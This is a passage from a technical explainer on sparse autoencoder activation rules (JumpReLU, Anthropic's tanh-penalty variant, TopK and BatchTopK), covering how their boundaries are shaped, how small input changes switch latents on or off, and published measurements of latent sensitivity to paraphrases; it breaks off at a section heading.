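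The training method could leave the threshold near the edge of a cluster of false detections. In *Jumping Ahead*, thresholds start at 0.001 and the optimiser has no momentum. If a threshold rises through the cluster into a completely empty gap, it stops receiving a gradient as soon as no scores fall in its window. If nothing else changed, it would then stop about ε/2 above the highest false detection. Real scores probably have few gaps that clean, so this is a limiting case. A later section examines how many inputs lie near the thresholds of trained SAEs.

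### Anthropic's variant

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (January 2025) described in *Circuits Updates* how Anthropic's interpretability team trains JumpReLU SAEs. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting, and said they had not tested all their choices extensively. Their method keeps the jump and the windowed slope for the threshold, but it changes the penalties, which changes which parameters respond to an input near the boundary.

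In place of the L0 penalty, the variant uses

λ_S Σ tanh(c · a_i‖d_i‖), with c = 4

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. With a decoder direction of length 1, an activation of 0.1 incurs 38% of the full penalty λ_S, an activation of 0.5 incurs 96%, and an activation of 1 incurs almost all of it. The penalty is therefore nearly a fixed amount per latent for strong activations, but its slope also pushes weak activations down, as an L1 penalty does.

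Conerly and colleagues say that they let the gradient flow through the estimator to all parameters, not only the thresholds. In their formulas, as in *Jumping Ahead*, the derivative of an activation with respect to its pre-activation is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. But the penalties differ in the gradient they pass back. The L0 step in *Jumping Ahead* passes none to the pre-activation, whereas the tanh penalty depends on the activation, so its gradient reaches the encoder weights and bias of every active latent. The encoder can therefore learn to avoid weak activations, so sparsity doesn't depend only on the thresholds.

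The second addition, which the team calls the pre-act loss, is for latents that are off. It has a very small weight, λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with values of 10 to 20 for λ_S, and its purpose is to prevent dead latents, which almost never activate. There are two versions of its formula. The one in the January 2025 post is

λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − a_i)‖d_i‖

Since a_i is zero for an inactive latent, this version can lower the threshold but can't raise the pre-activation. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) follows Anthropic's method but uses the pre-activation p_i where the post has a_i. That version can both lower the threshold and raise the pre-activation, which fits the name and the purpose better.

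With that version, the response to an input depends on where the latent's score falls:

| Latent's score | *Jumping Ahead* | Anthropic's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Below the window | No response | The pre-act loss slightly raises the score and lowers the threshold |
| In the window, below the threshold | Only the threshold responds | The threshold responds, and the pre-act loss acts as above |
| In the window, above the threshold | The threshold responds, and the encoder and decoder respond to the reconstruction error | The same, but the tanh penalty also lowers the score |
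| Above the window | The encoder and decoder respond to the reconstruction error | The same, with a tanh penalty that fades as the activation grows |

In this version, the pre-act loss for each inactive latent is λ_P times its margin, θ_i − p_i, times the length of its decoder direction, so it very slightly penalises wide margins. The tanh penalty pushes weak activations down towards the threshold. Neither penalty pushes inputs away from the threshold, but the reconstruction error can outweigh both, so we can't conclude from the penalties alone that this variant leaves more inputs near it.

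The variant also uses a much wider window, with ε = 2. Anthropic scales its inputs to a mean length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions, so this value can't be compared directly with the original 0.001. For a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, √n is 48. If the decoder directions have length 1, an ε of 2 then corresponds to about 0.04 for inputs of length 1, which is still about 40 times as wide as the original window. The team initializes the logarithm of each threshold to 0.1, so thresholds start at about 1.1 and the first windows run from about 0.1 to 2.1. The wider window lets many more inputs move each threshold, but their average gives less information about what happens exactly at the boundary.

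For a similar reason, the rule θ_i = √λ doesn't apply to Anthropic's variant. *Jumping Ahead* gives L0 its own artificial slope, so the threshold's gradient includes the full penalty for an active latent. In Anthropic's variant, the gradient reaches the threshold through the slope of the tanh penalty. With an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1, that slope is only about 0.005λ_S, although switching the latent off would lower the penalty by nearly λ_S. The resulting gradient does not estimate the slope of the average loss, even with a very narrow window.

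Despite this, the method seems to find sensible thresholds in a simple test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. Over a wide range of penalty weights, the SAE's L0 stayed close to 11.

They also trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found that the average threshold rose with L0. The encoder biases rose too, and the researchers suggest that the higher thresholds partly offset them. More latents can activate despite higher thresholds because the boundary's position depends on θ_i − b_i. If the bias rises by 0.3 and the threshold by 0.2, the boundary moves inward and the latent is active on more inputs, but the jump in its activation at the boundary grows by 0.2. An SAE with more active latents can therefore also have larger jumps in its reconstructions, unless the decoder directions shrink to compensate.

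## How does a TopK rank cutoff make latents displace one another?

A latent in a TopK SAE switches on when its pre-activation reaches the rank cutoff, which is the k-th largest pre-activation on that input. There are no thresholds to train. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU with a new threshold for every input, set so that exactly k latents pass it.

That threshold depends on the other latents' pre-activations. Latent i is in the top k when its pre-activation p_i is above c_i, the k-th largest pre-activation among all the other latents. In the running example with k = 2, latent 2 competes with pre-activations of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.03, so c_2 is 0.50 and latent 2's margin is 0.02. Unlike a JumpReLU threshold, which is fixed after training, c_i changes with the input x.

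Although its latents displace one another, TopK avoids shrinkage because it needs no L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the active set on each input and searching for the positive activations that best reconstructed it. In ReLU SAEs, these activations tended to be larger than the encoder's. In TopK SAEs, the differences were smaller and didn't favour either direction.

### Boundaries are ties

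Suppose that latent i is in the top k and latent j is just outside it. They swap places where p_i = p_j, which is where

(w_i − w_j) · (x − b_dec) = b_j − b_i

This is a hyperplane perpendicular to the difference between the two encoder directions, and its distance from x is

|p_i − p_j| / ‖w_i − w_j‖

Crossing most of the hyperplane where two latents tie doesn't change the active set. With k = 2, a tie between the first- and second-ranked latents changes nothing because both stay active, and a tie between the third and fourth changes nothing because both stay inactive. The tie matters only where one latent is ranked k-th and the other (k+1)-th. A TopK latent's boundary is therefore made up of flat pieces, each where it ties with a different latent, while a ReLU or JumpReLU latent's boundary is a single hyperplane.

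Moving x at right angles to w_i leaves p_i unchanged, so it cannot switch latent i on or off under ReLU or JumpReLU. Under TopK it can, because it may raise another latent's score, p_j, above p_i. A latent can therefore switch off while its own score rises. If a change in x raised latent 2 from 0.52 to 0.53 and latent 3 from 0.50 to 0.54, latent 2 would drop out of the top two. A latent just outside the top two can likewise switch on while its score falls, if the score of a latent in the top two falls below it.

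In the running example, latent 2 falls from 0.52 to 0.49 and latent 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If x moves in a straight line, they tie halfway, at 0.505. By then latent 2 has fallen by only 0.015, and latent 3's rise of 0.005 has closed the rest of the initial 0.02 gap.

The top-k gap is the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations. If every encoder direction has length 1, a disturbance of length δ to the input changes each pre-activation by at most δ, and so changes the difference between any two by at most 2δ. No latent can enter or leave the top k if the gap is larger than 2δ. For example, a gap of 0.02 rules out swaps for any disturbance shorter than 0.01.

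The nearest tie is often further away than the guaranteed minimum, because only latents with opposite encoder directions can close the gap that quickly. For two encoder directions at right angles, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is about 1.41, and a gap of 0.01 puts the tie 0.007 away. If their cosine similarity is 0.995, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is only 0.1, and the same gap puts the tie 0.1 away. The nearest tie may therefore be between two latents whose scores differ by more than the top-k gap.

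Near-duplicate latents tend to have closer scores, but a given change in x also shifts the gap between them less, so they are no safer from a swap. When the biases are equal, the gap p_i − p_j is the dot product of w_i − w_j with x − b_dec. Dividing the gap by ‖w_i − w_j‖ gives the distance to a swap, which therefore depends on the direction of w_i − w_j but not its length. Two similar latents can have a tiny score gap on nearly every input and still be no closer to a swap than two unrelated ones.

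### How far the reconstruction jumps

At a tie, latents i and j have the same score, a. On one side of the boundary the reconstruction contains a·d_i, and on the other it contains a·d_j. Everything else is the same, so the jump is

a‖d_i − d_j‖

If the decoder directions have length 1, then ‖d_i − d_j‖² = 2 − 2cos, where cos is their cosine similarity. The jump is therefore

a√(2 − 2cos)

For the tie at 0.505 in the running example, the jump depends on how similar d_2 and d_3 are:

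| Cosine similarity | Jump in the reconstruction | Change in the list of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The last column is constant because one activation always falls from 0.505 to zero while another rises from zero to 0.505, whatever the two latents represent. When the cosine similarity is 0.99, the list of activations changes ten times as much as the reconstruction.

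Swapping one near-duplicate latent for another would have little effect on the language model when the reconstruction is fed back into it. A detector built on latent 2 would stop firing, but one that accepted either latent would keep working. When the latents are unrelated, the reconstruction also loses one direction at a strength of 0.505 and gains a different one at the same strength.

When a JumpReLU latent crosses its threshold *a*, the reconstruction moves by a distance *a*. A TopK swap at the same score moves it further if the two latents' decoder directions are more than 60 degrees apart, and less if they are closer. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a swap between unrelated latents typically moves the reconstruction about 1.4 times as far as the JumpReLU crossing.

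A JumpReLU latent jumps by the same amount on every input, but under TopK the size of the jump depends on which competitor takes the latent's place and on the score at the rank cutoff. For a given set of scores, a larger k puts the cutoff further down the ranking, where swaps involve smaller activations.

The reconstruction error usually jumps too. Write r for what remains of x after subtracting b_dec and the contributions of the other k − 1 active latents. The squared error with latent i is

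‖r‖² − 2a d_i · r + a²

so the better choice is whichever latent's decoder direction lines up more closely with r. TopK chooses by pre-activation instead. In an SAE with tied weights and no encoder bias, two tied latents line up equally well with x − b_dec, and the one that overlaps less with the other active latents gives the smaller error. The ranking takes no account of those overlaps, so a swap may make the reconstruction better or worse.

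*Jumping Ahead* trains each JumpReLU threshold with a gradient that compares the latent's contribution to the reconstruction at the threshold with the sparsity penalty. In TopK training, by contrast, the main loss is the squared reconstruction error, and its gradient passes only through the selected latents, so it doesn't reflect whether a slightly different ranking would have selected a better latent.

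At least some of the latents just below the cutoff would improve the reconstruction if they were kept. Gao and colleagues took trained TopK SAEs and kept more latents than the k used in training. The reconstruction error continued to fall for values slightly above k, then became substantially worse as more latents were kept.

### When a latent in the top k is still off

With the ReLU that many TopK SAEs also apply, latent i is active when

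p_i > max(0, c_i)

If c_i is positive, the latent switches off when another latent outranks it and takes its place. L0 stays the same and the reconstruction jumps. If c_i is negative, the latent switches off when its score reaches zero, while it is still in the top k. No other latent replaces it, so L0 falls by one, and the reconstruction does not jump. Huang and colleagues report these two events separately, attributing the first to ordering and the second to magnitude.

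The running example shows the second event if k is 4 and the SAE has more latents, all scoring below −0.05. The disturbance lowers latent 4 from 0.03 to −0.01. The latent still ranks fourth, but the ReLU sets it to zero. When fewer than k latents have positive scores, a TopK SAE behaves like a ReLU SAE and no latent displaces another.

Hindupur and colleagues apply the ReLU before the selection instead of after it, which doesn't change the activations. A ReLU doesn't reorder positive scores, so the same positive latents remain active either way.

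When fewer than k scores are positive, the top-k gap depends on whether it is measured before or after the ReLU. After the ReLU, the k-th and (k+1)-th values are both zero, so the gap is zero, while before it the gap is the difference between two scores that are zero or negative. Neither gap measures how close any latent is to switching on or off, because two latents with negative scores can trade places in the ranking without changing which latents are active.

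Researchers who track which latents are in the top k can therefore count a latent as lost when it was never active. Huang and colleagues give an example from an SAE with k = 128 on GPT-2 small. One latent ranked 128th, the last place in the top k, on a sentence about the musical group BIGBANG, and 155th on a paraphrase. They warn that the original score in such cases is often not positive, which would mean that the latent was already inactive. When they measure how often latents survive a paraphrase, they count only latents with positive activations.

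### What happens when the input is scaled

In an SAE with no encoder bias, the score p_i is w_i · (x − b_dec), so multiplying x − b_dec by a positive number s multiplies every score by s. The ranking and signs don't change, so the same latents stay active and their activations scale by s.

A fixed threshold doesn't have this property. If the four latents in the running example have no encoder bias, scaling the centred input by 0.95 turns their scores into

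(0.855, 0.494, 0.475, 0.0285)

After scaling, TopK with k = 2 still selects latents 1 and 2, but JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.495 goes from having latents 1, 2 and 3 active to having only latent 1. A ReLU latent without a bias would be unaffected, as with TopK, because only the sign of its score matters. Scaling can switch a latent on or off when its score is compared with a fixed threshold or bias.

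Under TopK too, encoder biases can make the ranking of latents depend on the scale of the centred input. For example, if latent i has a dot product of 0.60 with the centred input and a bias of −0.10, it scores 0.50 and ranks above latent j, which has a dot product of 0.45 and no bias. Halving the centred input halves the dot products, but the biases stay fixed, so latent i scores 0.20 and falls below latent j at 0.225.

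Not all TopK SAEs have such a bias. Gao and colleagues define TopK without one, and found that adding one didn't change the final reconstruction error, although training converged slightly faster. Bussmann and colleagues include one in their formula.

The invariance also applies only to the centred input, x − b_dec. Multiplying x itself by s scales the centred input by s and adds (s − 1)b_dec, which can change the ranking. Gao and colleagues largely avoid this by rescaling every activation vector to length 1 before it reaches the SAE.

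Hindupur and colleagues describe the geometry when there is no encoder bias. The inputs that share an active set fill a pyramid of unlimited height with its tip at b_dec, and all the tie hyperplanes pass through that point. Moving an input halfway to b_dec keeps its active set the same but halves its distance to every tie. Whether a disturbance changes the active set therefore depends on its length relative to the length of the centred input, and inputs close to b_dec are the easiest to disturb.

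Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a single hyperplane can separate from the rest. If two concepts lie in the same direction from b_dec and differ only in strength, a TopK SAE without an encoder bias gives them the same active set.

### The regions between the boundaries

*SplInterp* describes, in general, the regions of inputs that share an active set, with or without an encoder bias. Under JumpReLU, a region needs one inequality per latent, which puts that latent above or below its threshold. Under TopK, it needs one for each pair of a selected and an unselected latent, or k(M − k) inequalities for M latents. The running example has four, and an SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128 has about 1.56 million, though most of these follow from the others.

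Each inequality keeps x on one side of a hyperplane, so the regions are convex under both rules. If two inputs have the same active set, every input on the straight line between them has it too. Under TopK, this is because the difference between two latents' scores changes linearly along the line, so a latent that scores higher than another at both ends scores higher all the way along. So once the active set changes along a straight line, the original set never returns.

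There is an exception in the theorem for two latents with identical encoder directions. The difference between their scores is the same on every input, so either one always leads or they are tied everywhere. Such latents have no boundary at which they could swap. (Adding a ReLU cuts the space along further hyperplanes, at p_i = 0, and the regions remain convex.)

A single TopK latent can nevertheless return after switching off. It is active in many regions, one for each active set that contains it, and those regions together need not be convex. Take three latents with k = 2, and let the input move in a straight line so that latent A's score stays constant:

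| Position on the line | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Active set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | {A, C} |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | {B, C} |
| End | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | {A, B} |

As an input moves in a straight line, a TopK SAE can switch latent A off when B overtakes it, then back on when C falls below it. This can't happen under ReLU or JumpReLU, where a latent is active on one entire side of a single hyperplane. A TopK latent that stays active after a large disturbance to the input might therefore switch off after a smaller one in the same direction.

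*SplInterp* also proves that the TopK regions form a power diagram, which is a generalisation of a Voronoi diagram. A Voronoi diagram divides space among a set of centres by assigning each point to its nearest centre. A power diagram also assigns each centre a weight and subtracts it from the squared distance, which gives heavier centres more space. In a k-th-order power diagram, each region contains the points that have the same k nearest centres by this weighted measure.

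For TopK, the centres are the encoder directions. If x is already centred, and latent i has the weight 2b_i + ‖w_i‖², then

‖x − w_i‖² − (2b_i + ‖w_i‖²) = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i · x + b_i) = ‖x‖² − 2p_i

Since ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, the latents with the largest scores are those with the smallest weighted distances. When all the encoder directions have length 1 and there are no biases, the weights are equal, and TopK selects the k latents whose encoder directions are nearest to the centred input.

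The ‖x‖² term cancels when one compares two latents, so the borders between regions are flat. (A figure caption in *SplInterp* calls the borders of a power diagram curved, but its definition gives flat ones.)

The regions of a TopK SAE can't vary freely, because they all share the same encoder directions. *SplInterp* shows that the region for each active set has a centre at the average of the selected encoder directions. With four latents and k = 2, there are six possible active sets and so six centres, but no four encoder directions in a plane place those centres at the corners of a regular hexagon. Moving one latent's encoder direction to fix one boundary also moves the centre of every active set that contains that latent.

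### BatchTopK changes the boundary after training

During training, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs. A larger activation on one input can therefore displace a smaller one on another input, even when both belong to the same latent.

Take the first input of the running example, with scores (0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.03), in a batch of two with k = 2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight scores:

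| Scores on the other input | Active on the first input | Active on the other input |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.20) | {1} | {1, 2, 3} |
| (0.30, 0.10, 0, 0) | {1, 2, 3} | {1} |

Latents 2 and 3 flip even though the first input hasn't changed. The effect is weaker in real batches, which are much larger. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 inputs, so with k = 32 they kept about 131,000 activations per batch, and changing one input hardly moves the cutoff. Even in training, the cutoff therefore acts almost like a shared threshold that varies a little from batch to batch.

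At inference, Bussmann and colleagues remove the dependence on the batch. They take the smallest positive activation in each of a number of batches and average these values to obtain a single threshold:

θ = E[smallest positive activation in a batch]

The SAE then applies the JumpReLU rule to every latent with this same θ. Latents no longer displace one another, and L0 can change by one at a time. If the decoder directions have length 1, every latent also has the same jump, θ.

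At inference, a BatchTopK SAE with θ = 0.495 would behave like the JumpReLU row of the running example, where latent 2 switches off and no other latent takes its place. Flip rates measured on TopK SAEs therefore don't apply to BatchTopK SAEs used this way.

Letting the number of active latents vary between inputs seems to help reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activation vectors better than TopK did on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, at the same average number of active latents. Under BatchTopK, the inputs with the fewest active latents were mostly the marker that opens a text, where the activation vector contains little information. TopK still activates k latents on these inputs, as long as enough scores are positive.

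Gao and colleagues replaced the rank cutoff of an ordinary TopK SAE with a fixed threshold after training. The reconstruction was as good as with the rank cutoff only if the threshold left fewer latents active, on average, than the SAE had used in training. The difference nearly disappeared when they trained the SAE on two reconstruction losses at once, one with k latents and one with 4k, but this made the reconstruction at k slightly worse.

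## How often do real inputs fall near a ReLU or JumpReLU boundary?

A small disturbance can switch a latent on or off only if the latent's score is close to the boundary, so how often this happens depends on the density of scores there. The same density determines how fast a JumpReLU threshold moves in training.

### From density to flips

Let θ_i be the pre-activation at which latent i switches, which is its threshold under JumpReLU and zero under ReLU. As before, ρ_i(θ_i) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at θ_i. Disturbing the input changes the latent's pre-activation by Δ_i.

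Suppose that Δ_i is 0.01. The latent flips only if its score was less than 0.01 below θ_i, in which case it switches on. The share of inputs in that narrow strip is about 0.01 times the density. If Δ_i is −0.01, the latent switches off on the inputs in an equally narrow strip above θ_i. Averaging over disturbances of different sizes gives

P(latent i flips) ≈ ρ_i(θ_i) · E|Δ_i|

where E|Δ_i| is the mean size of the change, ignoring its sign.

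The rule assumes that the density is roughly constant over the distance the score moves, so it fails for large changes. It also assumes that the disturbance is independent of the score. Without this second assumption, the rule still works if E|Δ_i| is the mean size of the change among inputs at the boundary, because only inputs near the boundary can flip.

This probability, unlike a margin, doesn't depend on how a latent is scaled. Doubling the latent's encoder direction, bias and threshold doubles every Δ_i, but it also spreads the scores over twice the range, which halves their density.

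Adding up the latents gives the expected number of flips per input:

E[flips] ≈ Σ ρ_i(θ_i) · E|Δ_i|

This holds even if latents tend to flip together, because the average total number of flips is the sum of each latent's average. But an average of one flip per input could mean ten flips on every tenth input and none on the rest.

If the disturbance is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, about half of the flips switch a latent on and half switch one off. L0 then stays about the same on average while the active set changes, so a stable average L0 is no evidence of a stable active set. (This applies to a finished SAE with fixed thresholds, unlike the training runs in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, where added noise moved L0 itself.)

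### An illustrative count

The numbers in this example are invented. An SAE has 16,000 latents, of which 50 are active on an average input. Every latent has a density of 0.03 at its boundary, and a disturbance changes each score by 0.002 on average. Each latent then flips on 0.006% of inputs, which is about one flip per input across all 16,000 latents. Half of the flips turn a latent off, so the average input loses about 1% of its active latents.

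A disturbance ten times as large would cause about ten flips per input. If five latents switch off and five switch on, the two active sets share 45 of the 55 latents that appear in either, and their Jaccard overlap is 0.82.

Suppose the input and the encoder directions have length 1, in a space of 2,304 dimensions like that of Gemma 2 2B. A disturbance in a random direction changes a latent's score by about 1.7% of the disturbance's length on average, so it would have to be about 12% as long as the input to change scores by 0.002. A disturbance along one latent's encoder direction could change that latent's score by the same amount with a length of only 0.002.

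The density of 0.03 is consistent with the rest of the example. An average latent is active on 50/16,000, or about 0.3%, of inputs. If its scores above the threshold fall off exponentially, with an average excess of 0.1, the density at the threshold is 0.003/0.1 = 0.03. More generally, if every latent has this exponential tail with an average excess of m, the densities add up to L0/m. The number of flips then depends on how many latents are active (L0) and how far their scores exceed their thresholds on average (m), so making the SAE wider does not add flips if both stay the same.

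In this example, a flip typically changes a ReLU latent's activation by at most about 0.002, but it changes a JumpReLU latent's activation by at least the latent's threshold of 0.2.

### What the histograms show

Applying the rule to a real SAE requires the density of scores at each latent's threshold, ρ_i(θ_i). Rajamanoharan and colleagues base the JumpReLU training method on this density, but the histograms in *Jumping Ahead* and in the main text of *Gemma Scope* show how often each latent fires. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the learned thresholds in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, which seem to rise with depth, but a threshold's value doesn't show how many scores lie near it.

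A latent's flip rate depends on how many of its scores lie right beside its threshold. Its firing frequency doesn't measure this, because it is the share of scores anywhere above the threshold. If a latent fires on 0.3% of inputs, those scores could all be far above the threshold, or most of them could be just over it.

One could estimate the sum of the latents' score densities at their boundaries by counting the latents that score within a small distance h of their boundaries on each input, averaging the count over many inputs and dividing by 2h. In the illustrative SAE, about ten latents per input would score within 0.01 of their boundaries.

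The firing frequencies suggest that some latents flip more often than others. In *Jumping Ahead*, fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents fire on more than 10% of tokens. That could be as many as 78 latents, which together would account for about eight or more of the latents active on an average token. If density at the threshold rises with firing frequency, as in the exponential example, each of them would flip about 30 times as often as a latent that fires on 0.3% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that these very frequent latents tend to be less interpretable, so some of the flips may involve latents that researchers would not rely on.

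### Is there a gap at the boundary?

Few inputs would fall near a boundary if it lay in a gap between the scores of inputs that contain a feature and the scores of those that don't. But the two sets of scores can overlap, as they do in a toy distribution from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper on Gated SAEs. In this example, half of the inputs contain the feature, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The scores of the other half are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

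The density of this mixture is 0.20 at a score of 0 and 0.43 at a score of 2, and it never falls below about 0.17 in between. Moving the boundary from 0 to 1 cuts the share of feature-free inputs that activate the latent from 50% to 16%, but lowers the density at the boundary by only about an eighth. A threshold can therefore remove most false detections and still leave almost as many inputs near the boundary, where a small change in score can switch the latent on or off.

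Real features are usually present on far fewer than half of inputs. If the toy feature were present on 1% of inputs, the dip would disappear and the density would fall steadily as the score rises. A trained encoder may separate inputs with the feature from those without it better than this invented distribution does, but the example shows that a latent can be useful without a gap between the two groups.

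Indirect evidence suggests that the scores in ReLU SAEs have no gap around zero. Gao and colleagues found that a light L1 penalty followed by a cutoff at test time sometimes works better than a heavier penalty that gives a similar L0. The cutoff discards the weakest activations, so the lightly penalised SAE must have had many weak activations that contributed little.

An experiment in the Gated SAE paper also suggests that real inputs often fall near a ReLU boundary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders with an optimisation procedure that chose the latents for each input. When they allowed 30 latents per input, the best standard ReLU decoder came from an SAE whose own encoder activated about 100. They suspected that latents with very low activations were distorting L0, the count of active latents. If so, many of the 100 were only just active.

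The evidence for JumpReLU is weaker. The thresholds in *Gemma Scope* train with a window only 0.001 wide, so some scores must have fallen within 0.0005 of them during training. The finished SAE may still have few scores that close, because a threshold stops moving once no scores fall within its window.

*Gemma Scope* also tests the effect of small rounding errors. The researchers trained the SAEs in 32-bit precision, then ran both the SAEs and the language model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. The curves relating L0 to the language model's loss hardly changed, which is reassuring for anyone who feeds reconstructions back into the model. But the curves average over many tokens, and latents that switch on can offset latents that switch off, so the test doesn't show how many latents the rounding flipped.

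### Latents lost when a noun gains an adjective

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether a phrase like "yellow shovel" keeps the latents that "shovel" activates and adds some for "yellow". They put each of 200 nouns into a fixed sentence, added up to five adjectives before the noun, and compared the active latents at the noun's position with and without the adjectives. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M and a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents.

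Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents switched off. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. The first adjective usually switched off the most latents, and in deeper layers it alone switched off about half of the noun's latents.

The language model carries information from the adjective to the noun's position, so the activation vector there may change a great deal, and losses on this scale don't show that the latents had narrow margins. The density rule applies only to small changes, so it can't be used to infer a density from these loss rates.

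Bolik and colleagues also looked at the scores of lost latents that the same SAE had detected elsewhere in the computation on the longer phrase, mostly at the noun in an earlier layer. They classed the scores of about 80% of these latents as "near-zero" at the noun in the layer where the loss occurred. Only a few were clearly negative.

It is tempting to conclude that most lost latents had only just missed their thresholds. For JumpReLU, though, the near-zero band runs from −θ to θ, where θ is the latent's threshold. It is centred on zero, while the boundary is at its upper edge. With the threshold of 0.495 from the running example, the band takes in very different cases:

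| Score after adding the adjective | Class | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Near-zero | 0.005 |
| 0.03 | Near-zero | 0.465 |
| −0.49 | Near-zero | 0.985 |
| −0.50 | Negative | 0.995 |

A tiny disturbance could switch the latent in the top row back on, but the one at −0.49, which is in the same class, would need a change of almost twice the threshold. The 80% figure shows that the noun's activation vector gives weak evidence for these latents rather than strong evidence against them, but it doesn't show that they were close to switching.

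Bolik and colleagues mostly read the result in this more limited way, as latents dropping out without active suppression. But in an appendix they describe the near-zero class as "near-threshold inactivity", and falling in the near-zero band doesn't show that a latent is near its threshold. A narrower band just below θ would test that description. It would also help to know how many of the latents that are inactive both with and without the adjective fall in the near-zero band. If most of them do, finding 80% of the lost latents there would not set those latents apart.

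The figure is also limited to lost latents that had been active elsewhere in the computation. These were about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers, so the near-zero group makes up roughly half of all latents lost there. Previously active latents were a smaller share of those lost in early and late layers.

The band has a different meaning for a ReLU SAE, whose boundary is at zero. Bolik and colleagues set the band's half-width to 0.1 for SAEs without learned thresholds. A lost ReLU latent has a score of zero or less, so it counts as near-zero if its score is within 0.1 of the boundary. In the ReLU SAEs they tested, on Mistral 7B, almost all the previously active latents that were lost had scores below that range, which, taken at face value, means they had not narrowly missed the boundary.

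But whether 0.1 is a short distance depends on the scale of the scores. The researchers derived the value from an argument about angles between vectors of length 1, then applied it to scores computed from activation vectors of varying length. They acknowledge that this introduces a scale factor and consider it minor because it doesn't change a score's sign, but it does change which scores fall within a fixed band. If typical scores in the Mistral SAEs are around 10, a latent with a score of −0.2 is very close to switching, although the researchers would class it as negative.

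For GPT-2 small, whose SAEs use TopK, neither class accounted for many of the lost latents, probably because a TopK latent can switch off with a clearly positive score when other latents outrank it. The Llama 3.1 8B results resembled those for Gemma, but the near-zero scores for Llama are hard to interpret because the paper describes its SAEs as TopK in one place and JumpReLU in another.

### Adding random directions instead

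Another experiment in the same study is closer to the independent disturbance in the density rule. Bolik and colleagues took a randomly weighted sum of up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions, rescaled it to the length of the activation vector at the noun, and added it to that vector. They repeated this 50 times for each example.

When the weights included both positive and negative values, the Gemma SAEs generally lost few latents. Although the disturbance was large, the result also applies to shorter ones in the same direction, because a JumpReLU latent is active on one entire side of a hyperplane and so any latent that survived the full disturbance would survive a shorter one. Most of the latents active on these nouns do not seem to have been just above their thresholds, at least relative to the small effect a random disturbance can have in the 640 dimensions of Gemma 3 270M.

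When all the weights were positive, the early and middle layers of the Gemma models lost latents at rates similar to those caused by adjectives. Bolik and colleagues suggest that interference between overlapping directions partly explains this. The sum may also be less random. If the decoder directions share a component, it adds up when the weights are all positive instead of largely cancelling as it does with mixed signs, so a sum of the same total length would push many latents in a consistent direction.

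The SAEs for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost many latents regardless of the signs of the weights. For Mistral's ReLU SAEs, this fits the indirect evidence that many ReLU latents are only weakly active. But the Mistral and Gemma SAEs also differ in their language models, widths and training methods, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to the activation function.

The experiment counts only latents that switch off. Nearly all of an SAE's latents are inactive on any one input, and those just below their thresholds could switch on under the same disturbance. A Gemma SAE might therefore keep most of its originally active latents on and still have a noticeably different active set.

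## How often do real inputs fall near a TopK cutoff?

Under TopK, an input lies near the boundary when its k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations are almost equal. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between them in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. It was below 0.01 on about 10% of inputs when k was 32, and on 54% when k was 128. They conclude that a large k makes some latents unreliable, because when the gap is small, rewording a sentence can push a latent below the cutoff without changing the sentence's meaning. But small gaps explain the lost latents less well than they suggest.

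### Feature sensitivity

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures reliability as feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading its known activating examples, which may show that it responds to watermelons but not how many mentions of watermelons it misses.

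For each latent, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and had it write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In a JumpReLU SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

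Poor generated texts don't seem to be the reason. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. However, the results exclude latents with too few examples and latents that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. In the SAEs with a million latents, these exclusions removed 79% of the latents.

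Huang and colleagues use a narrower version, which compares each text with its own paraphrases. Write A_i(x) = 1 if latent i is active on text x. Its sensitivity is then

S_i = E[ P(A_i(x′) = 1) ], averaged over texts x with A_i(x) = 1

where x′ is a random paraphrase of x. A sensitivity of 0.6 means that a latent active on a text stays active on 60% of its paraphrases. Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, since a latent that responds to a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase replaces that word.

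### Crowding rises with k, not with width

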